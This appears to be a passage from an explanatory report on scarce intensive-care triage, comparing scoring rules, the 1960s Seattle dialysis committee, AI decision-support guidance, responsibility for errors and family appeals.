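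Britain also came close to adopting a national score. In late March 2020, officials had a draft that added 0 to 6 points for age, 1 to 9 for frailty and more for other illnesses, and subtracted one point for women. Anyone who scored above 8 would not get a ventilator.

| Patient, with no other illness that counts | Age | Frailty | Sex | Total | Ventilator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 71 who needs help with shopping | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | No |
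| Woman of 71, equally frail | 4 | 5 | −1 | 8 | Yes |
| Man of 82 who is managing well | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | No |

The last row shows the danger of adding up points that nobody has tested together. About 70% of the European patients over 80 at that level of frailty survived at least 30 days after an emergency admission. Those patients did not have COVID-19 and not all needed ventilators, but a rule that excludes such a group outright needs much stronger evidence.

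Health officials reportedly rejected the draft, and the health service issued no national triage rules. The Intensive Care Society, which represents British intensive-care staff, later told doctors to consider the same three factors of age, frailty and other illnesses, but without a score or a threshold, even if ventilators ran out nationally. This avoided the errors in the table, but it meant two doctors could reach opposite decisions about the same 71-year-old man. It is unclear how often British doctors used frailty to refuse intensive care, because the surge was smaller than people had feared. Anecdotal reports describe patients who died after being refused intensive care, possibly because of their age and frailty.

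### AI tools as support for doctors

Guidance on AI in medicine mostly concerns a doctor treating one patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) set out six principles in 2021. The first is to protect human autonomy, which the WHO says means that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The WHO also called for ways for people to question decisions based on algorithms and to get redress if those decisions harm them.

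The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist doctors. Under its principles, qualified people should step in at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences, and doctors should apply their own judgement earlier when the possible harm is greater. Refusing life support is among the gravest harms, so a hospital that followed this advice would have the triage officer assess patients near the cut-off before looking at the software's ranking.

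The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* also concludes that AI systems should support decisions and not act on their own, partly because there is no definitive evidence that they improve survival. Most were trained at a single centre or on a narrow group of patients.

Keeping a doctor in control is harder when software ranks several patients at once. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* identifies tools that affect more than one patient as a separate ethical problem, because they can build bias or a contested moral choice into the order of treatment. If a doctor rejects a suggested drug dose, only that patient's care changes. But moving one patient up a list moves another down, and the second patient's doctor may be in a different hospital and never learn of the change.

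*The ethics of ICU admission* (2026), from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), introduces a discussion of proportionality, meaning that the benefits of intensive care should justify its burdens for the patient. Before ranking patients, doctors should ask whether they ought to provide intensive care as well as whether they can, taking into account the patient's wishes, the uncertainty of the forecast and the fair use of beds. A risk score informs only part of this decision. Two patients might have the same predicted 40% chance of survival, but only one would accept weeks on a ventilator for that chance.

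When beds run short, the patient's wishes carry less weight. *Admission to intensive care* explains that doctors must then refuse some people who want treatment and would benefit from it, and that those people will probably fare worse as a result. It is still worth asking patients what they want, because anyone who would decline intensive care should not be considered for a bed.

### The advice side by side

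| Body | Position on scores | What should count | Who decides | Can a patient or family challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCCM, 2026 | No recommendation on triage tools | Left open | Clinicians, for now | Not among its questions |
| ELSO, 2020 | Priorities, without a score | Youth, few other illnesses, health-care work | Each hospital, case by case | No route specified |
| ECMO Delphi panel, 2023 | No evidence-based score exists | Age, other illnesses, failing organs | ECMO centres, under regional policy where needed | No route specified |
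| SIAARTI, 2020 | No score | Chance of survival, years of life | Doctors, with a second opinion in hard cases | No, the second opinion is for doctors |
| Swiss academy, 2020 | Criteria, without a total score | Short-term survival | Senior intensive-care doctors | The authorities never applied the rules |
| NICE, as amended in 2020 | Frailty scale for over-65s | Frailty, as a prompt for discussion | The treating team and critical care specialists | No route specified |
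| WHO, 2021 | AI allowed as support | Safety, fairness, openness | People, not software | Yes, in principle |
| AMA | AI allowed as support | Medical need and likely benefit | Doctors | Patients who are refused are owed an explanation |

These bodies give far more guidance on which factors should count in rationing than on what a family can do when it thinks a decision is wrong. The WHO's call for redress covers all of health care and sets no time limit, so compensation after a death or a review that took a month would satisfy it. Neither would help a patient who needs a ventilator tonight. The Pittsburgh policy comes closer to meeting that need, with an independent panel for families who contest the withdrawal of a ventilator. A hospital writing its own rules could extend this to initial refusals and have someone on call who can recheck the data and hear an objection within the hour.

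## Who should make the final decision

Refusing someone a bed involves three decisions, which different people can make. The first is about values, such as whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, and how low a chance of survival is too low. The second is an estimate of the particular patient's chances. The third is which patient gets the available bed.

Each decision can go wrong independently. Suppose a hospital refuses Maria, whose chance of survival is 35%, and gives the bed to Ruth, whose chance is 80%. The hospital may have been wrong to count only lives and not years of life. Maria's 35% may have come from a mistyped blood result. Or the policy and both estimates may have been sound, but Ruth had told her daughter that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, and nobody asked. A more accurate score would not have prevented the first or last mistake.

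### Where the choice really happened

The official decider is often the last person to touch a case, after other people have settled most of it.

| Case | Official decider | Where the choice mostly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh policy | Triage officer | In the points table the hospital adopted, and in the cut-off its leaders set twice a day |
| SOFA and Black patients | Triage officer | Partly in the choice of SOFA, whose errors put some Black patients lower |
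| ECMO | The ECMO team | In the centre's limits and capacity, and with whoever took the call |
| Zhu and colleagues' index | Nobody yet, as it has only run on old records | In the outcome the networks learned to predict, and in the cut-offs |
| Minas Gerais | Regulating doctor | Disputed: with the doctor, says the state; in the score, says the family |
| Germany under section 5c | Two specialists | With the specialists, within a criterion that parliament had fixed |
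| French intensive-care units | The senior doctor | With that doctor, though the number of free beds may have played a part |
| SCCM guideline | Clinicians, for now | In each hospital, because the panel made no recommendation |

Thomas and Helen changed places in the priority order twice as Pittsburgh revised its policy, although neither became sicker and the triage officer had no say in the revisions. According to UPMC, hundreds of hospitals were adopting the first version, so the values of a few people at one university could have determined who got a ventilator in towns they had never visited. A promise that "a doctor makes the final decision" applies only to the choice between patients on a given night and doesn't address who writes the rules for ranking them.

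### Seattle's seven volunteers

Doctors have no special training in whether a young person's life should count for more than an old person's, which is a reason to let other people choose the values. In Seattle in 1961, a committee made up mostly of people who were not doctors chose the patients too. The year before, the physician Belding Scribner had invented a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that people with permanent kidney failure could use a dialysis machine repeatedly. The city's new dialysis centre had room for only a few of them, so the county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon to pick them, anonymously and without pay. Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine.

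Doctors screened the candidates first. They advised the committee to refuse everyone over 45 and all children, and said there were no other guidelines. The members then limited treatment to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. According to Alexander, the early rules raised a remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four. At those odds, the rules removed about 46 of every 50 patients, and the committee chose one of the remaining four after discussion.

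The committee considered the remaining patients' income, net worth, education, marriage, children and emotional stability. Alexander used members' memories to reconstruct one meeting, at which the committee had five candidates for two places. The banker suggested eliminating a housewife whose family could not afford to move to Seattle. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader reasoned that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

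The article caused a national controversy. Critics charged that the committee was judging social worth, a person's expected contribution to society. Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, agrees that this was the main criterion and that it proved entirely subjective. A 1968 law review article called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", referring to the unmarried writer who lived alone in the woods. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reports that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being selected. John Darrah, the minister, told the newspaper that the members were never conscious of any bias, but that a committee like theirs would naturally lean that way.

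The committee also had defenders. Scribner called it a "fairly reasonable and simple solution to an impossibly difficult problem", according to the medical magazine Proto (2020). Christopher Blagg, who later directed the centre, argues that somebody had to choose because dialysis was expensive and machines were scarce. He estimates in *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* (University of Washington Magazine) that the committee accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable people it considered between 1962 and 1967. The acceptance rate was lower at first. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, reports that the committee turned down seven of the first 17 people, and all seven died. Congress made the committee unnecessary in 1972, when it extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure.

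Leaving the choice to doctors would not have kept judgments of social worth out of it. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, recalls that, with no lay committee advising him, the London dialysis pioneer Shaldon thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. The Seattle committee's more serious fault was that the same seven people chose the values and the patients at the same time, in secret. They could decide that church work mattered because a churchgoer was on the list, and nobody outside the committee could object.

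### Who should set the values

In *What Should We Learn From Early Hemodialysis Allocation*, Gutteridge and Bosslet (2019) found the criteria for ECMO as vague as dialysis criteria once were. They want citizens to help set the limits in advance, in public, and in a form that people can challenge and revise. They propose deliberative democracy, in which a small representative group hears the evidence, debates it with the help of a facilitator, and agrees on an answer. Britain's NICE has used a council of 30 citizens in this way to discuss questions such as when a patient's age should count. ELSO could convene a similar group for ECMO and ask which illnesses should rule out treatment, or whether only regional centres should offer it.

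Under this arrangement the citizens never see a patient's file, so they cannot reward a particular churchgoer. They could still agree on an unfair rule. A group with no disabled members might well have approved NICE's first frailty advice. Courts and anti-discrimination law therefore have to limit what the public may choose. In *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023) ask what clinicians in the federal government should do when local triage rules disadvantage Black patients. Moosa, Maree and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*, found that South Africa's national guidelines for choosing dialysis patients had led to biased selection, and rewrote them with the people affected.

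Hospitals should not let software supply the values by default. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on allocating scarce medical resources. The models judged moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but they consistently ignored it when allocating treatment, even more so when they had longer to reason. Many ethicists would agree that responsibility should not count, but a hospital that used such a model to rank patients would be taking a side in that dispute without anyone having chosen it.

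### Who should estimate the patient's chances

A score is a better starting point than one doctor's impression, because researchers can check it against thousands of outcomes and correct it. Someone who has examined the patient still needs to check the data and add what the score leaves out.

Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that probabilities are meaningless for a single patient, so a predicted death rate of 10% is no different from one of 90%. That can't be right for triage, because a hospital that gave 100 beds to patients with a 10% death rate would see about 90 survive, compared with about ten if the rate were 90%. But they are right that data alone cannot settle how much treatment a 10% chance of survival justifies, since that is a question of values.

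### Who should choose tonight

Suppose Irene and Joseph both need the last bed, and each will almost certainly die without it. The score puts Joseph's chance of survival with the bed at 55% and Irene's at 50%. Irene's doctor has been with her since morning and believes she began to respond to treatment an hour ago, after her last blood test.

If the treating doctor decides, this knowledge counts, and Irene has someone on her side when she is too ill to speak for herself. Doctors feel a strong duty to speak for their patients. In the survey *Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic*, intensive-care specialists for brain and nerve conditions were uncomfortable handing over responsibility for their patients, but 78% wanted a team from several specialties to do the triage.

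But Joseph's doctor may say the same about Joseph. The bed then goes to the patient whose doctor is more senior or argues better. Alexander noticed this in Seattle, where the committee depended on case histories and some doctors wrote better ones than others. If Joseph is waiting in another hospital, he may have nobody in the room to argue for him. Treating doctors should therefore give evidence for their patients and leave the choice to someone else. On an ordinary night, the intensive-care doctor who takes referrals may already be that person, since they are treating neither patient. But if one of the patients is already in the unit, that doctor has the same conflict of interest.

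A triage officer can ask both doctors the same questions and distinguish new facts from hopeful impressions. But the officer has to rely on the doctors' accounts of their patients. Under the Pittsburgh policy, one officer may be on duty for up to 13 hours, and a tired officer can be swayed by prejudice as easily as a treating doctor can be swayed by loyalty to a patient. A second decision-maker reduces that risk. *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for hospitals, recommends at least two, such as the heads of intensive care and the emergency department.

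A full committee would dilute individual bias further, but Seattle's committee met every two weeks, and *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out that doctors have to allocate ventilators within hours, and sometimes minutes. The paper suggests that video meetings make a committee more practical than it used to be, although members would still have to leave other patients to attend.

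A fixed rule gives the bed to Joseph no matter who is on duty or how well his doctor argues. People can read the rule and object to it before they fall ill, and staff can apply it in seconds. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* proposes such a rule for ventilators and suggests using it for ECMO too. The rule gives priority to patients with the best chance of survival and the shortest expected treatment, and uses other criteria only if too many patients remain. The paper offers it as a guide for fast decisions with little information, and acknowledges that it will not always do the most good in a particular case.

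Under the rule, Irene's last hour doesn't count, and neither would the reason for Paul's low coma score. But allowing exceptions can bring back the unfairness that the rule removed. In 1963 an Asian-American man whom the Seattle committee had rejected for being over 45 came to a meeting with his lawyer, the only time the members met a candidate. Darrah told the Los Angeles Times that the members were so shaken they bent the rule and accepted him. Other people over 45 had no lawyer and presumably died. A hospital can avoid this by listing the grounds for an exception in advance and checking every patient near the cut-off for them, whether or not anyone asks.

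A further option is an algorithm that nobody can override. Shaw, Sethi and Block (2021), in *Five things every clinician should know about AI ethics in intensive care*, imagine a hospital that uses AI recommendations to make triage less subjective and to remove treating doctors from the decision. Supporters can argue that if the forecasts are better than the doctors', every mistaken override leads to a death, and that a powerful family cannot put pressure on a program. The emergency-department study in which nurses added nothing to a model's accuracy supports their case.

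But this argument concerns people who second-guess a forecast. Someone who corrects a wrong blood result, or reports that Ruth does not want a ventilator, is not disputing the forecast. Even a hospital that fully trusts its algorithm should allow such corrections, because the algorithm cannot be more accurate than its data. If records later show that overrides on other grounds led to more deaths, the hospital can forbid those overrides and still allow corrections.

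The best arrangement is therefore a triage officer who starts with the ranking by score, can depart from it on published grounds, and can consult a second senior doctor. For Irene, the officer would ask what had changed in the past hour. If her blood pressure had risen on a lower dose of the drug supporting it, staff could enter the new values and rescore both patients. If her doctor had only a hunch that she would do well, Joseph would get the bed. For ECMO, the central service that the Delphi panel suggested could take the officer's role.

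### When a score decides

A hospital can appoint a triage officer and still have a score that decides in practice. Four questions help to show whether it does.

1. Does the score's order take effect if nobody acts?
2. Does a doctor have to justify departing from the score, but not following it?
3. Is there enough time to examine a case and depart?
4. Does anyone ever depart?

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the score decides, whatever the policy calls it.

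It is easy to overlook who has to justify a decision, because doctors can be pressed to follow a recommendation without anyone forbidding them to depart from it. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, in *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), points out that a recommendation has statistical backing and the institution's approval, and that the institution expects a doctor who departs from it to explain why. The risk of having to face a lawsuit alone also pushes doctors to follow the recommendation, as does lack of time. Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues (2024), in *Algor-ethics*, write that urgency pushes intensive-care doctors towards fast, intuitive thinking, which makes it easier to rely too much on an AI system.

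Officers may also rarely depart from the score because it is good, so a hospital should plant errors in practice cases during a drill and count how many the officers catch.

Letting a score decide is not always wrong. AHMC's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) states openly that the score "will determine" a patient's first triage category. The Pittsburgh policy comes close to this by forbidding the triage officer to use any principle outside the document. When the rule is stated openly, patients can see that it made the difference and can argue with the people who wrote it. A hospital that uses such a system misleads families if it tells them that a doctor weighed everything.

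### One hospital with two designs

Suppose a hospital has ten free beds and 24 patients who need one. Software ranks the patients by SOFA score, and the hospital assigns the beds at eight in the evening. Under both designs, the written policy gives the triage officer the final decision.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the officer does nothing by eight | The software assigns the beds | A deputy takes over, and no bed goes out unsigned |
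| To follow the score | One click | One sentence of reasons |
| To depart from it | A form and a second signature | One sentence of reasons |
| When the officer gets the list | 7.50 pm, which leaves 25 seconds per patient | 7 pm, which allows seven minutes for each of the six nearest the cut-off and one minute for each of the others |
| Departures last month | None in 600 rankings | 18 in 600 rankings |
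| Planted errors caught in a drill | None of ten | Eight of ten |

One of the 24 is Omar, who is eleventh and just misses a bed. The laboratory machine counted 45,000 platelets per microliter of his blood, which adds 3 points to his SOFA score. But platelets sometimes clump in the test tube, which makes the machine count too few. A technician saw clumps under the microscope and wrote in the notes that the true count was probably normal. Without the 3 points, Omar would be sixth.

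Under the first design, the officer has 25 seconds for Omar and sees only his total, so Omar does not get a bed. Under the second, Omar is one of the six patients nearest the cut-off. The officer reads the note, moves him up and writes one sentence. The patient who was tenth loses the last bed, so the officer also has to tell that patient's doctor, who may know something that changes the order again.

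The second design takes an hour of a senior doctor's time at every round, when other patients also need that doctor. The 18 departures do not prove good judgement either. To assess them, the hospital would have to follow up both the patients who gained priority and those who lost it. If it cannot spare the hour, it would do better to publicly call its system a fixed rule and have a nurse check the data.

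### Does responsibility disappear?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), he argued that systems that learn, such as neural networks, are so unpredictable and opaque that it is hard to hold their designers or operators fully responsible for a particular result. Harm can then occur with no one clearly responsible for it.

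The argument does not apply to SOFA, a table of points that anyone can read, but it is stronger for an index like Zhu and colleagues'. Suppose the index ranks Irene too low because of an odd combination among its 43 measurements. The designers tested it properly, the hospital checked its calibration, and the triage officer saw nothing unusual. It would be unfair to blame any of them for her death.

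Critics reply that this problem is not new. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a gap, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from diffusion, where several people are. Most triage mistakes look like diffusion. In Irene's case, somebody chose to use an index whose errors nobody could foresee, and that person can be asked why. Doctors have always made reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong, and families could still ask them to explain, even when they had done nothing blameworthy.

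Spreading responsibility among many people can be nearly as bad as leaving no one responsible if everyone points to someone else. This can happen without a machine, as it did with Seattle's dialysis committee. Alexander described the committee as a buffer that spared doctors from choosing among their own patients. Its members were anonymous, so a rejected patient's family could not ask anyone for a reason. The minister on the committee told her that he would explain his vote to any man he had voted against if they ever met, but the committee's secrecy made such a meeting very unlikely.

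Hospitals can prevent this by naming who is responsible for each of the three decisions before a shortage begins. The public body or hospital board that adopted the policy is responsible for its values. Hospital leaders are responsible for choosing the score, testing it on their own patients, and providing enough staff to review it. The triage officer is responsible for noticing what a careful doctor would have noticed in the time available. An officer who follows the score therefore keeps some responsibility, but only in proportion to their power to do otherwise. Because the officer had 25 seconds per patient, most of the responsibility for Omar's refusal lies with whoever designed the system. Software companies should also be responsible for their part. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) warn in *“Just” accuracy?* that companies otherwise have a reason to build programs that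 are ever harder to inspect.

### Reasons, and an appeal that comes in time

The University of Pittsburgh considers telling patients and families about a triage decision a required part of a fair process. The triage officer informs the treating doctor first, and the two agree on who will speak to the family. Whoever does so may explain which medical facts affected the decision, and that race, disability and insurance did not. If both doctors take part, the officer stresses that the treating doctor did not make the decision and that it arose from the extraordinary circumstances of the emergency.

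That last explanation is kind to the treating doctor, but it leaves out that people chose the rule, even though the emergency caused the shortage. The hospital owes the family the main facts that put their relative behind someone else, the rule that made those facts matter, the name of the body that adopted it, and a quick way to object. It can provide all of this without revealing anything about the other patient. It should also write down the reasons at the time, while the officer still remembers them.

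Norman Daniels's theory of "accountability for reasonableness", which Moosa and colleagues used in South Africa, requires a transparent process, public reasons, and a way to revise decisions. Objections to the policy need a different procedure from objections to a decision about one patient. An objection to the policy, for example that age should not break ties, belongs in a public review, because it cannot be settled in an hour and granting it for one patient would be unfair to the rest. Under the 2021 Pittsburgh policy, which provides for part of this review, a separate team that includes experts in health equity should periodically check outcomes for unintended disparities.

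An objection about a particular patient has to be heard the same night. Pittsburgh allows appeals against an initial refusal only for mistakes in the scoring, so Omar's family would probably succeed, but Paul's might not, because his coma score followed the instructions exactly. Appeals should therefore also be allowed when the score misrepresents a relevant fact. While a second doctor checks, staff could use the temporary ventilation that the policy already allows, so that the appeal does not leave a bed empty for long.

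Many patients will have nobody to appeal for them. A family that sleeps at home, speaks another language or trusts doctors completely may never object. The hospital should automatically recheck the refused patients nearest the cut-off, so that a second look does not depend on a lawyer, as it did in Seattle in 1963.

### Justifying an opaque score to the person refused

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, because the evidence showed that they worked. On this view, a hospital that refused to use an accurate program because nobody could explain it would harm patients to follow a principle that medicine does not otherwise follow.

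Rueda and colleagues reply that rationing is different, because a fair process matters as well as a good result. Their example is the allocation of donated livers. The established score, MELD, uses three blood measurements. Neural networks match donors and recipients more accurately but cannot show how much each fact counted, so a patient's job or neighbourhood might influence the result through other data. The lithium comparison is also weak because a patient who takes lithium accepts not knowing how it works in the hope of getting better, while a patient whom an opaque score refuses loses a chance of treatment so that someone else can live.

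London's side still has a good answer for that patient. Suppose 1,000 people will need intensive care next year, and 700 would survive under a readable rule and 715 under an opaque score. Before anyone falls ill, choosing the opaque score raises their average chance of survival from 70% to 71.5%. The hospital can tell the patients it refuses that it chose the score before anyone knew who would need a bed, when they had the same reason as everyone else to want it.

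This answer depends on how the gain is shared. Suppose 800 of the people belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority, and 70% of each group survive under the readable rule. Under the opaque score, 592 of the majority (74%) and 123 of the minority (61.5%) survive. The total is still 715, but the score has made members of the minority worse off from the start, so the hospital cannot honestly tell them that using the score was in their interest.

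Public opinion gives London some support. Rueda and colleagues cite research in which people valued both accuracy and explanation, but preferred accuracy when they had to choose between the two for allocating scarce treatment. Members of citizens' juries mostly made the same choice for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice. These people answered before they needed a bed, which is the right time to choose a rule, but a patient whom the rule has just refused may also want to know whether the program made a mistake.

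An opaque score can therefore be fair to a patient who is refused treatment because of it, but only if trials have shown that it saves more lives, no group has a lower chance of survival under it, and staff can check and correct the data. The hospital must also show that no readable rule does nearly as well. In *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0*, opaque AI programs sorted patients better than a readable German guideline, but a rule that combined AI with human knowledge also beat the guideline and performed about as well as the AI alone. Zhu and colleagues' index has not yet met these conditions.

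Even a score that met all of them would explain only the forecast. Rueda and colleagues argue that a prediction is not a decision, and that a hospital that cannot explain how its program works should still tell patients why it adopted the program and what ethical criteria it used. Beil and colleagues add that doctors' thinking is opaque too, but that a doctor can be asked to justify a conclusion. Although those justifications are not always accurate, as the Amsterdam study showed, a family can still question a doctor's reasons and correct a mistaken fact, provided the doctor has the power to change the decision.
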